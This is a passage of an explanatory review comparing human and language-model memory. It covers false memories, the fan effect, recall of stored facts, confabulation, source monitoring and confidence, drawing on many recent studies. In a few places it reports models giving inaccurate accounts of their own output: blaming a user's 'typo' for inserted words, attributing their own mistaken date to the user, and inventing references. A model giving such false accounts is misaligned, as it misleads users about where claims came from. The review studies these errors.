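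The argument meets only half of the fifth test. If a model's true statements were by-products of next-word prediction, that would bear directly on how it produces factual claims, but the measured effects are differences of degree. The effect of task frequency shrank from GPT-4 to o1, although o1 was still much more accurate when the right answer was a likely sequence of words.

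## Do people and models misremember in the same way?

Most classic experiments on human memory use words, so researchers can give them to a language model with few changes. If people and models recall things in similar ways, the lists and questions that mislead people should also mislead models to a similar extent.

Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, ran seven such experiments, mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They classed five of the results as human-like, though one only partly, and two as different from people's.

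### Words that were never on the list

In the false-memory experiment, Cao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 study 120 words from eight of the lists that Roediger and McDermott had used with students, each with its theme word missing. The model then judged test words as old or new. It judged every studied word old, even after solving arithmetic problems in between. It also judged 11.4% of the missing theme words old, compared with 5.3% of other unstudied words. Two small models with downloadable weights, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, judged every theme word new.

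In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) gave six other models 12 lists in a single message and then asked about 168 words one at a time. They repeated the test with 30 variations in wording and layout. The table shows how often each model accepted each type of word, with Roediger and McDermott's students for comparison.

| | Studied words | Missing theme words | Other unstudied words |
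|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 86% | 84% | 2% (unrelated), 21% (weakly related) |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 11.4% | 5.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.8% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.1% | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.8% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.3% | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4.1's result goes in the same direction as human false memory but is far smaller, though Cao and colleagues call the two "highly consistent". The students accepted theme words 63 percentage points more often than even weakly related words, while for GPT-4.1 the gap between theme words and other unstudied words was six points. GPT-4.1 could nearly always tell a theme word from a studied one, which the students could hardly do.

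De Langis and colleagues concluded the opposite, that larger models are not susceptible to this kind of false memory. Of the smaller models they tested, Gemma 2 9B showed the clearest effect. Qwen2 7B accepted even more theme words, but only because it was bad at the task and accepted unrelated words just as often.

The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions, since most models in both showed a weak effect or none. It is still unclear why GPT-4.1 made some of these errors when the larger open models made almost none. It may have been more inclined to answer "old" in general, since it also called some ordinary unstudied words "old". The instructions may also matter, since de Langis and colleagues found that rewording a task could reverse which of two models did better. Nobody has tried both sets of instructions on the same model. Another limitation is that Cao and colleagues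 ran each condition only once on their two small models.

### Facts that share a person or a place

People who study a list of sentences take longer to decide whether "The doctor is in the park" was on it if other sentences put the doctor in the bank and the school. They can also become less accurate. The psychologist John Anderson identified this slowing, called the fan effect, in 1974. The fan of a person or place is the number of studied facts that include it.

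GPT-4.1 studied 32 such sentences. Its accuracy was 99.1% when each person and place appeared once, and 91.5% when each appeared twice. Psychologists often measure how well someone tells old items from new ones with a quantity called d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

A hit is a correct "old" response, a false alarm is an incorrect "old" response, and z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. Across the lists in this experiment, the model's d′ fell from about 4.1 to 3.1 as the fan rose from one to two. In a human experiment from 1977, people's d′ fell from 3.92 to 2.45. The model's results were much closer to people's here than on the word lists.

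Cao and colleagues then used made-up names for objects and places, with fans from 1 to 20. In each run the model studied 980 pairs. The test mixed these with 980 recombined pairs, each joining an object and a place that the model had studied only in different pairs. Hits stayed near the maximum, at 97.0% for a fan of 1 and 98.8% for a fan of 20, but false alarms, in which the model accepted a recombined pair as one it had studied, rose from 16.9% to 52.5%.

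Two theories of human memory make different predictions here. In Anderson's theory, ACT-R, a cue such as "doctor" has a limited amount of strength to share among the facts connected with it. The strength of the link from cue j to fact i is

Sⱼᵢ = S − ln(fanⱼ)

where S is the maximum. Going from a fan of 1 to a fan of 20 takes about 3 off the strength, so real pairs should become harder to recognise. Global-matching theories hold instead that people compare a test item with everything they studied and add up the similarities. A recombined pair should then seem more familiar the more often its two parts appeared.

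To compare the theories, Cao and colleagues took the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability for "old" to its probability for "new". For real pairs the average rose from about 6.6 to 8.3, although ACT-R predicts a fall. For recombined pairs it rose from about −4.7 to 0, where the two answers are equally likely. These results fit global matching better.

The human evidence is mixed. In a 1983 experiment, false alarms rose from 9% at a fan of 1 to 22% at a fan of 4, while hits did not fall consistently. This resembles the model's pattern. In the 1977 experiment, false alarms rose from 3% to 7%, but hits also fell, from 98% to 90%. Neither experiment tested a fan above 4, and it would be unreasonable to ask a person to study 980 pairs of invented names in one sitting.

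### Which results count as a match?

People usually recall the first and last words of a list better than those in the middle, which psychologists call the serial position effect. GPT-4.1 showed no such effect on 12-word lists, and Cao and colleagues count this as an important difference. But the model recognised every word at every position, so its scores could not show whether position affects its memory. They also tested the model on recognition but compared it with a human curve from free recall, and they note that the human curve is usually flatter in recognition.

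Some of Cao and colleagues' other classifications are debatable too. The model's accuracy fell as the list grew from 32 to 40 pairs, and they count this as a match with people, though they acknowledge that well-controlled experiments find little or no such decline in human recognition. When they replaced the people and places with nonsense strings, the model's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 96.8%, with fewer hits and more false alarms. People show the same pattern, but Cao and colleagues class the result as a difference because the model's decline was so small. By that standard, the small word-list effect should also count as a difference.

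### The list is still in the context

A more basic problem with these experiments is that students take the test from memory, while a model still has the list in its context, like a student with the list on the desk. The arithmetic problems don't change this, because they only add text after the list.

That could explain most of the mismatches. A model that can look up whether "sleep" is on the list is unlikely to confuse it with a studied word, and should recognise the middle of a short list as well as the ends. De Langis and colleagues suggest that models encode information more reliably than human short-term memory does, but they also call comparing the two on memory "inherently flawed".

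The students' errors are also about something that happened minutes earlier, whereas most factual claims rest on general knowledge. When a person gets a capital city wrong, the closest equivalent in a model would be an error that comes from its weights.

In *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation*, Šardi and Repovš (2025) propose an experiment that would deal with both problems. They plan to adapt the word-list method to long-term memory and give people and models parallel tasks with ambiguous or misleading cues. They expect models to confabulate more when the cues are vague, but they report no results.

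An earlier paper, *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect* (Roberts, Moore and colleagues, 2024), gave models a list containing half the members of a category, such as birds, and asked whether a particular bird was on it. Two of the six models, Mistral and SOLAR, were less sure that a bird was missing from the list if people considered it a typical bird, such as a robin. The models could only have learned which birds are typical from their training, so their weights affected the answer. But this was only a partial test of recall from the weights, because the list was still in the context. The effect also disappeared for birds that were on the list. Roberts and colleagues compare the effect to looking through a deck of cards, where it is easier to overlook a common card than a strange one, and caution that it may be too weak to cause actual errors.

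### Facts in the weights that a model cannot recall

Someone may recognise a school friend's name but be unable to recall it when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for a similar gap between recognition and recall of facts that models learned in training. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, without a search engine.

To test whether a model had a fact in its weights, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appeared. If the model could supply the answer more than half the time, it counted as having encoded the fact. To count as knowing the fact, it also had to answer four ordinary questions about it, two in each direction. For example, it had to say where the band Oasis played their first gig (the Boardwalk club), and which famous band played their first gig there.

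The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Yet without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of the facts. Obscure facts were particularly hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited Wikipedia pages and could directly recall 84.6% of those it had encoded. For the least-visited pages, it had encoded 94.5% of the facts and could directly recall 63.3% of those.

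When models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and far fewer of those they had not encoded. None of the facts required several steps of deduction, so Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has stored. They compare this to finding a word on the tip of one's tongue by thinking about related things.

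GPT-5 showed the reversal curse when it had to recall facts directly. It recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the text, and 74% when the question reversed that order. Models no longer did worse on reversed questions when they could choose from a list of answers. People, too, can often recognise an answer that they couldn't recall.

This is better evidence of a resemblance than the word lists, because the facts came from the models' weights. But Calderon and colleagues didn't give people the same questions, and they don't claim that the underlying processes are alike. A library with a poor catalogue also has more books than its readers can find, so storing facts that are hard to retrieve doesn't show that models remember as people do. The evidence would be stronger if the same hints helped people and models recall the same facts.

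### Moses, Noah and knowledge that goes unused

People often answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, even when they know that Noah built it. Psychologists call this failure to apply knowledge the Moses illusion, or a semantic illusion.

Early and smaller language models often gave the same answer. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that the models matched the question to a familiar pattern without checking its details, much as people seem to do. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023) tested models on similar trick questions, including one about where whales have their gills, and found that the human-like errors had disappeared in GPT-4. Models may still accept false assumptions in less familiar questions, a problem reported in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*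 (2025).

An error can therefore arise because a model lacks a fact or because it fails to use one it has. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose a way to tell these apart. If a model answers a question wrongly, they ask again using up to 30 paraphrases, different instructions and different settings for picking tokens, without adding any information. They sort the errors into three groups:

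- **Semantic illusion:** at least one version of the question gets the right answer.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no version gets the right answer, but the model says at least once that it is unsure.
- **Confabulation:** the model is wrong every time and never expresses doubt.

This meaning of "confabulation" is narrower than Hinton's. Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on trivia questions. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. When one of the instructions also invited the models to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. Most of the seemingly persistent confabulations had depended on the models not being offered that option.

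Methods that use a model's uncertainty to find and correct errors fixed about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only about 4% of the confabulations. This supports the idea that the two kinds of error have different causes.

However, a single right answer is weak evidence that a model has a fact. For a typical question in the semantic-illusion group, only 13–17% of the paraphrases produced the right answer, and some of those could have been lucky guesses. Calderon and colleagues used a stricter test, requiring more than half of the answers to be right. The term "semantic illusion" is also imprecise here. The trivia questions were not designed to contain a mistake like "Moses", so many of these errors may be closer to forgetting a name until the question is rephrased.

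Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, used a test closer to the Moses case. They wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. In their example, the scientists are Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, and the added fact is that the physicist "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". A model that answers "Einstein" has followed the strong association between Einstein and relativity despite the "not". Across eight set-ups of models from four companies, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Models often made these errors even though they got the relevant facts right when asked separately.

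Models made similar errors on questions about everyday choices. Hu and colleagues describe a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. On 500 questions of this general type, a Gemini model made 18 mistakes and a DeepSeek model made 182.

McCoy and colleagues argued that common answers have an advantage when a model is unsure. Hu and colleagues offer a similar explanation and prove that, under certain assumptions, a model will follow the more common of two associations. But one of those assumptions is that the details of the question don't change the balance between the associations. The proof therefore describes what happens when a model ignores the decisive detail, but doesn't explain why the model ignores it. People who say "two" also follow a strong association and overlook a decisive detail,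 but nobody has shown that people and models overlook it for the same reason.

### A clinical distinction applied to a small model

*The Character of Confabulation* (2026) applies the clinical distinction between spontaneous and provoked confabulation to a language model. It starts from Michael Kopelman's 1987 study of patients with Korsakoff syndrome and Alzheimer's disease. As adapted for the model, spontaneous confabulations are confident, elaborate and coherent, while provoked ones are shorter wrong answers to direct questions.

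The study turned these descriptions into three measurements: how certain the model was of each token, how much it elaborated on its answer, and how far its stated confidence differed from its actual confidence. It applied them to 200 responses that a very small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, gave to trivia questions. The resulting labels agreed fairly well with human labels for 50 examples.

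| | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to answer | 0% | 69% |
| Answered correctly | 17% | 3% |

With reasoning on, 29% of the responses counted as spontaneous confabulation and 37% as provoked. With reasoning off, the model correctly answered only about a tenth of the questions it attempted, so its refusals had made it hard to see how little it knew. Accuracy alone would not have shown how much its behaviour changed.

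The clinical labels fit less well. In patients, spontaneous confabulation happens without a question, but every response in this experiment answered one. The model's "spontaneous" confabulations were the more elaborate of its provoked ones. Switching reasoning on also changed the model from mostly refusing to mostly confabulating, with no change to its weights. That looks very different from a patient whose brain damage has weakened their control over memory. The measurements are useful for describing wrong answers, but they are not evidence that the model has a version of the patients' disorder.

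### What the errors show about causes

A much simpler system than a chatbot can reproduce the word-list errors. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) used an embedding model, a network that turns texts into vectors so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. They counted a word as "remembered" if its vector was close enough to those of the listed words. When they set the cut-off to exclude every unrelated word, 58.3% of the theme words missing from the lists still counted as remembered. They put the human rate at about 55%, and argue that any system that organises information by meaning and retrieves it by similarity will tend to make this error.

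Those two figures are close partly because of which human result is used. The 55% matches Roediger and McDermott's rate for students who wrote the theme word down unprompted, but the embedding test is more like recognition, where the students accepted over 80%. The test still shows that theme words are central to their lists by meaning alone, which gives people and language models the same reason to mistake a theme word for a listed one. People often make this mistake because they have only the features of a memory to judge by, whereas GPT-4.1 can usually avoid it because it still has the list.

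Interference between memories is another plausible shared cause. Barman and colleagues simulated forgetting over 30 days and found hardly any without competing memories, but adding 10,000 competitors produced a forgetting curve close to the human one. Calderon and colleagues cite a related possibility in language models, that learning new facts after pretraining may undermine the use of old ones. But interference is a very general explanation, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that theories with incompatible assumptions can predict the same memory errors. Even a close match between the errors of people and models would therefore leave open whether they use the same procedure.

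Mismatches are just as hard to interpret. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that people usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs, and ask whether something without that feeling could still have beliefs. Similarly, we can ask whether a model that doesn't make a typical human memory error could still be remembering. A person who remembered all 12 words on every list would show no serial position effect, but we would still say they were remembering. The absence of a human error is evidence against a shared capacity only if that capacity would have produced the error under the same conditions.

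People and models have not yet been tested under the same conditions, so none of the mismatches passes the third test for a fundamental difference. Researchers could change that by fine-tuning a model on the word lists and testing it without the lists in its context, or by letting people keep the lists in front of them. They could also check whether the same lists mislead both people and models. People often falsely remember "sleep", but the list built around "butterfly" never produced the error in Deese's experiment. If a model answering from its weights made its mistakes on the same lists as people, that would be much stronger evidence of a shared cause than a similar average error rate.

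## Can people and models tell where a claim came from?

Suppose Maria is planning a talk on bridges with a chatbot, and early on it wrongly writes that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1952. Twenty messages later it writes, "As you mentioned, the bridge opened in 1952." The chatbot has lost track of who supplied the date and attributed its own mistake to Maria. If she asks where it learned that the bridge is made of steel, it needs a different ability, naming a text from its training.

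Most people can say who told them something an hour ago, but not where they learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Researchers have tested whether models can do either.

### Who supplied the word?

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted a task that psychologists use with people. They tested six models that anyone can download: four versions of Google's Gemma 3, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4. The task used pairs of related words. For half the pairs, the model received both words and had to repeat the second. For the other half, the second word was blank and the model had to fill it in. The model then labeled the second word "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own) and reported its confidence.

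When the source question came immediately, every model identified its own words correctly 100% of the time, but a model that always answered "internal" would also score 100%, and most of the models leaned towards that answer. Results on supplied words varied much more. Llama 3.3 70B scored 94% when it did the whole task in one message and 100% in four steps, while the smaller Gemma 3 12B scored 48% in four steps. Some errors began before the source question, when a model wrote a different word instead of copying the supplied one.

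In a second experiment, each model worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any source questions. It then saw the first word of each pair and said where the second word had come from. In half the runs, it also received feedback on its previous answer. The researchers ran each model 200 times in each condition, which gave 72,000 source judgments.

| When the source question came | Own words correct | Supplied words correct |
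|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 100% | Varied widely by model |
| After a delay, no feedback | 38% | 76% |
| After a delay, with feedback | 57% | 57% |

After the delay, models without feedback attributed most of their own words to the experimenter.

### Separating ability from a preferred answer

The 76% for supplied words could also be misleading, because a model can score well on them by answering "external" most of the time. The measure d′, also used in the fan-effect experiments, corrects for this. It is the z-value of the hit rate minus the z-value of the false-alarm rate, where a hit is calling one of the model's own words "internal" and a false alarm is calling a supplied word "internal". Two invented models illustrate d′, given that z is 0.84 for 80% and −0.84 for 20%.

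| | Own words called "internal" | Supplied words called "internal" | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 20% | −0.84 − (−0.84) = 0 |
| Model B | 80% | 20% | 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68 |

Both models correctly label 80% of the supplied words. But Model A labels both kinds of word "internal" equally often, so its labels don't indicate where a word came from.

The average scores from the experiment without feedback give a d′ of about 0.4, but the models differed widely. Most could hardly do the task and had a d′ near 0, while Llama 3.3 70B did fairly well, reaching 2.0 with 10 pairs and 1.6 with 20. Even a perfect score in the shorter runs would give a d′ of only about 2.8, because those runs tested just five words of each kind and Ranjan and colleagues applied a correction for extreme scores. Size alone doesn't explain the difference between models, because the largest in the group was Llama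 4, not Llama 3.3 70B.

In the shorter runs, feedback raised Llama 3.3 70B's d′ to 2.3, but after that the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. Gemma 3 12B's d′ fell to −0.95, so it tended to give the opposite of the right answer.

These failures are surprising because the word pairs were still in the conversation. To answer correctly, a model only had to find the pair and check whether the second word had been blank. Models in the word-list experiments also had the list in their context, and they rarely confused it with anything else. The context length might explain some of the difference. The researchers left it at the software's default setting, and if that was too short for a whole run, the earliest pairs were no longer in the model's input.

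### How people do on similar tasks

Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, gave 45 people 288 familiar pairs, such as "Laurel and Hardy" and "bacon and eggs". People saw or heard either the whole pair or just the first word, in which case they had to imagine the second. They then said the pair aloud or to themselves. After every 24 pairs, they got the first words again, mixed with new ones, and judged whether they had perceived each word's partner, imagined it, or not been given that word before. They were more likely to mistake an imagined word for a perceived one than the reverse. Speaking the pairs aloud made their judgments more accurate.

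After a delay, both people and models therefore tend to credit words to someone else. People often assume that they would remember making something up, so if they don't remember any effort, they attribute the word to another person. Ranjan and colleagues think the source monitoring framework also fits their models, since supplied words should leave more perceptual and contextual detail. But for models with a d′ near 0, this tendency is little more than a preference for one answer, so it isn't evidence of what they retained.

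They also report that relatedness has opposite effects in people and models. If someone sees "bread" and thinks of "butter", the word comes so easily that they may later believe they read it. Models were slightly better at copying related pairs, and relatedness made them a little more confident whether or not they were right. But this compares confusion about sources in people with copying in models. Relatedness had almost no effect on the accuracy of the models' source judgments, which is the measure that matters most here.

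People and models may differ more clearly in how they respond to feedback. *Reality Monitoring, Fast and Slow*, a conference abstract by Ranjan and Odegaard (2024), reported that telling people how accurate they were, rather than how fast, improved both their source judgments and their confidence judgments about imagined items. Feedback also made the models better at identifying their own words but worse at identifying supplied ones, and their confidence became less informative.

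No people took the models' version of the test. Ranjan and colleagues compare their results with earlier human studies, which used different instructions and different numbers of trials. People in those studies did well above chance but far from perfectly. The models were also small and fairly old, and did only one kind of task. Even so, Llama 3.3 70B's score shows that a language model can do this task.

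### A week after working with a chatbot

Word pairs are an artificial test, but people also lose track of who produced much longer work. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, asked 184 people to suggest solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean. Participants came up with each idea either alone or with a chatbot, then wrote a sentence about it, again either alone or with the chatbot. A week later, they saw 40 of these sentences mixed with 20 new ones and had to say how they had produced each idea and sentence.

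People were best at identifying the source when they had done everything alone. When they came up with the idea with the chatbot but wrote the sentence themselves, their odds of correctly naming the idea's source were 95% lower. When they had the idea alone but wrote the sentence with the chatbot, the odds were 86% lower. Accuracy fell less when they used the chatbot for both steps.

When the odds of being right fall by 95%, accuracy falls by a smaller percentage. For example, if people were right about 95% of the ideas they had worked on entirely alone (an invented figure), their odds of being right would be 19 to 1. Odds 95% lower would be about 1 to 1, so they would be right about half the time. People also overestimated how well they had done, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

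Some of this difficulty comes from the task, because an idea developed in conversation with a chatbot may be partly the person's own. That makes "with AI" a less definite source than a word on a screen. But people often pick up facts through this kind of joint work. Someone who worked out a budget with a colleague may later not remember which of them supplied a figure, and may still state it confidently.

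### Words slipped into a model's answer

A model rereads its answer as it writes, so researchers can change the answer along the way. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) replaced every "the" in a model's output with an unrelated word, such as "canoe" or "scarf", while the model was answering simple factual questions. It tested 19 open models, with about 10,000 trials for each.

For every model, the text after a swap was harder to predict, on average, than its ordinary answers. Depending on the model, 62–97% of replies became incoherent or fixated on the odd word, and 1–46% remarked that a word was out of place. Fewer than 0.1% of all replies said that a word had been replaced. Asked for the capital of Australia, Gemma 4 31B wrote "Canoeberra is canoeberra. Wait, I mean Canberra." Another model apologised for writing "Rowboat" and claimed it had meant to write "That's all!" Others blamed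 a typo in the user's question.

The apology resembles choice blindness, in which people explain a choice they never made. But the experiment doesn't show that models can't distinguish their own words from inserted ones. Nobody had told them that interference was possible, and a typo is a far more common reason for an odd word. The internal signal may reflect oddness rather than authorship, since an out-of-place word should make a text harder to predict regardless of who wrote the word.

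In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and inserted the first words of its answer, such as "Haggis is". After the model completed the answer, they asked it whether someone else had written the opening. For five of the eight topics they tried, the model reported short insertions with a probability between 0.56 and 0.99.

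They then looked for what the report depended on. As the model reads a request, it stores internal information that it can use when generating later tokens. The researchers replaced this information with what the model stores when asked to describe haggis, and left the inserted opening in place. The probability of reporting an insertion fell below 0.01 for four of the five topics, and to 0.16 for the other. They also produced the opposite error by giving the model information from the haggis request after it had freely chosen another food, which made it report an insertion that had never happened. This worked for all eight topics, though not always at the same point in the answer.

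The model was apparently comparing what it had been set to write with what the answer contained. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar check of a model's earlier intentions against its output. Of all these experiments, this comes closest to human reality monitoring, because the system uses a trace of its own earlier processing as evidence of where the words came from. However, the demonstration was small, with one model and very simple requests.

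Training after pretraining seems to matter too. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that chat models were more certain about the next token when reading their own text than when reading another model's, while base models, which have only been pretrained, showed no such difference. The effect was almost absent in the smallest chat models and grew with size.

Models are much worse at recognising their own text outside the conversation in which they wrote it. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models asked which of ten models had written a passage did little better than chance. When asked only whether they had written it themselves, most rarely said yes. Other studies have found that models have some ability to recognise their own text. Outside the original conversation, a model has no memory of writing the passage and can only go by the style, as a person would with an unsigned paragraph they might have written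 years ago.

### Agents that act on their own wrong notes

In a method called Reflexion, an AI model that fails a task writes a note about what may have gone wrong and reads it before trying again. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined old records of GPT-3.5 using this method in a simulated household described in text. In 16 of the 50 tasks that needed at least one note, the model kept writing nearly the same note.

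None of the 121 notes from those tasks mentioned the right object. In one task, the model was told at the start of every attempt to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its notes were about a tomato and a microwave.

To test whether the notes were causing the failures, the researchers deleted them and ran the 16 tasks again. The model solved two tasks on the first attempt that had taken it seven and eight attempts with notes. Even without notes, it couldn't solve the other 14 in ten attempts, so bad notes can't have been the only obstacle there.

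Dixit and colleagues call this "memory confabulation" and link it to failures of reality monitoring. The records support the weaker conclusion that the model relied on its notes despite the correct instructions. It could have done so without taking the notes for observations, just as a person can follow a wrong shopping list while knowing who wrote it.

How often the models mixed up objects also depended on the model and the feedback. GPT-4o mini named the right object in all 142 of its notes but still solved only two of the 16 tasks. When a program gave GPT-3.5 the exact actions that had failed, it named the right object in 86% of its notes and solved three tasks.

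### Which text did a fact come from?

A chatbot that searches the web can cite the pages it finds, but its answer may not have come from them. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, point out that if a model already has "Paris" in its weights and then reads a page that says "Paris", you can't tell from its answer which one it used. They gave Llama 3.1 8B passages altered to contradict answers it had previously given from its weights. On 113 questions, it followed the passage 64% of the time and kept its original answer 31% of the time. On a different set, it followed the passage 94% of the time, so how often it does so depends heavily on the material.

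A citation can therefore be a good reason to believe a claim even if the claim didn't come from the cited source. People also cite sources this way when they look up a date they already know and cite the book that confirms it.

An earlier paper with the same main title, *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026), proposed a computer version of reality monitoring, which compares a model's internal activity with and without the document. Yu and colleagues tried a similar comparison to detect whether particular texts were in a model's training data. Across five small models, it scored between 0.505 and 0.510 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A test on a larger model was also inconclusive. The models may still contain a trace of having seen a text, but this method did not reliably detect one.

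Chatbots can do very badly when they have to cite from their weights alone. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, mention earlier studies in which chatbots invented 86% of their references, and in one case up to 91%. They also tested GPT-4.1, which scored 93% for answer accuracy on questions about scientific papers, but none of its citations named the right paper. On questions based on Wikipedia, 23% of its citations supported the claim. A Wikipedia title is often the name of the subject, so a model can guess it without remembering the article.

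Ordinary training does little to reward a model for learning where facts come from. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried adding that reward. They wrote 100,000 short documents about invented people and gave each one a code, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh", made from the surnames in it. They trained a model on all the documents with their codes, then taught it to cite codes when answering questions about some of the documents. It could then cite the others with reasonable success. Training on the same facts in different arrangements was important. Putting the code only at the end of each document wasn't enough for the model to cite documents it hadn't practised citing.

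Huang and colleagues extended this to Wikipedia articles, scientific papers, web pages and newly written fictional documents, using titles instead of codes. They trained models on passages with the title added at the end, either alone or along with practice questions that went from title to fact and from fact to title. After answering a question about the fictional documents, a seven-billion-parameter model ranked the right title first 54% of the time if its training included the practice questions, and 8% of the time if it didn't.

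Repeating the documents more often raised the model's accuracy at giving a title after reading the full document from 27% to 75%, but its accuracy at giving the title after answering a question fell slightly, to 6%. A model can evidently learn to recite the title that follows a text without learning which text a fact came from. Like the reversal curse, this shows that a model's recall depends heavily on the cues used in training.

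At least some of the trained model's citations must have come from a learned link between the fact and the document, not from guessing titles that sounded relevant. Huang and colleagues ranked all 6,822 titles by how close their meaning was to each question and answer. The right title came 208th on average, so choosing the closest title would rarely work. The model's citations were correct 56% of the time when the title was an obvious match, and still 40% of the time when hundreds of other titles were closer.

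This experiment doesn't show much about invented references, because the software only let the trained models choose from a list of existing titles. GPT-4.1 had no such restriction, which makes its scores look worse by comparison. It also couldn't have learned some of the web pages' titles, because another model made up those titles for the experiment.

### Is a missing source a difference in kind?

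People usually have no source in mind for general knowledge, and in the chatbot experiment they couldn't reliably say after a week whether they had come up with an idea alone. Both facts weaken the simple argument that people know where their facts come from and models don't, so it fails the second test.

A better argument is that people can identify the sources of some of their claims. Someone who says that Canberra is the capital of Australia may remember losing a quiz over it, and can then judge how much to trust what they remember about the capital. They might also infer a source ("I never studied geography, so it was probably television"). A model could make that kind of inference too, but to remember a source it would need to have stored something about the occasion when it learned the fact, along with the fact itself.

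Ordinary training on text stores information about sources only by accident, for example when a page includes its own title. But when researchers add titles to the text and train models to use them, the models can cite many documents that they couldn't cite before. Models therefore lack this information largely because of how developers choose to train them, so the argument fails the fourth test.

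One objection is that naming a title isn't the same as remembering a source. If Huang and colleagues had attached the wrong title to every document, the model would presumably have learned the wrong titles just as well, because it learns the citation as a second fact alongside the claim. People learn some sources this way too. A person may know that they heard a story from their grandmother only because their mother told them. But people also remember the voice they heard or the room they were in without being told, and nothing in the citation experiments corresponds to that.

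That difference is real, and it makes people's source memory much more flexible. A person can answer questions about a source that nobody prepared them for, such as whether they heard something before or after lunch. But the argument currently rests on what ordinary training leaves out. To test whether models lack the capacity, researchers could train one on unlabelled documents and ask it which facts had appeared together, or which it had learned first. If no model could answer such questions however it was trained, the argument would be much stronger.

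The evidence suggests that people and models differ in degree in how well they can tell where a claim within a conversation came from. Most of the small models could hardly tell their own words from supplied ones, but Llama 3.3 70B often could. A closely related model could detect an inserted opening by comparing it with what it had been about to write. People also make mistakes on such tasks, though usually far fewer than the weakest models.

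Even when people can't name a source for a fact, they may be able to tell that they learned it rather than invented it. The nearest equivalent for a model answering from its weights would be distinguishing a recalled fact from a guess.

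## Can people and models tell when they do not know?

Maria can't remember who won the Oscar for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, but she is sure she would recognise the name. She also knows at once that she doesn't know the winner's birthday. She can judge what is in her memory without retrieving it, which lets her say "I don't know" instead of inventing an answer. If models lacked this ability, that would be a good candidate for a fundamental difference.

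### The feeling of knowing

In 1965 the psychologist J. T. Hart tested whether this "feeling of knowing" is accurate. He asked students general-knowledge questions, and when they couldn't answer one, they judged whether they would recognise the right answer. They then tried to pick it from a list. They were right more often when they had judged that they would recognise it.

A year later, Roger Brown and David McNeill read people the definitions of uncommon words. People who felt that a word was on the tip of their tongue could often give its first letter or its number of syllables.

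*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of cue people use to make such judgments. Some come from the task, such as how hard a question looks, and some from the circumstances. Others, called mnemonic cues, come from the experience of remembering, such as how easily an answer came to mind. Cash and colleagues think chatbots can use cues from the task but almost certainly lack mnemonic cues, because they don't have the feelings involved.

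Confidence can be accurate in two ways, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls calibration and sensitivity. A person is well calibrated if they are right about 80% of the time when they say they are 80% sure. They are sensitive if they are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Someone who is right 70% of the time and always says "70%" is perfectly calibrated but has no sensitivity.

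People's calibration is imperfect. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025), people online each answered ten yes-or-no questions. They got 66% right and, on average, put their chance of being right at 70%. When they said they were 100% sure, they were right only 81% of the time. They rated nearly 35% of their answers as 50:50, and 54% of those were right.

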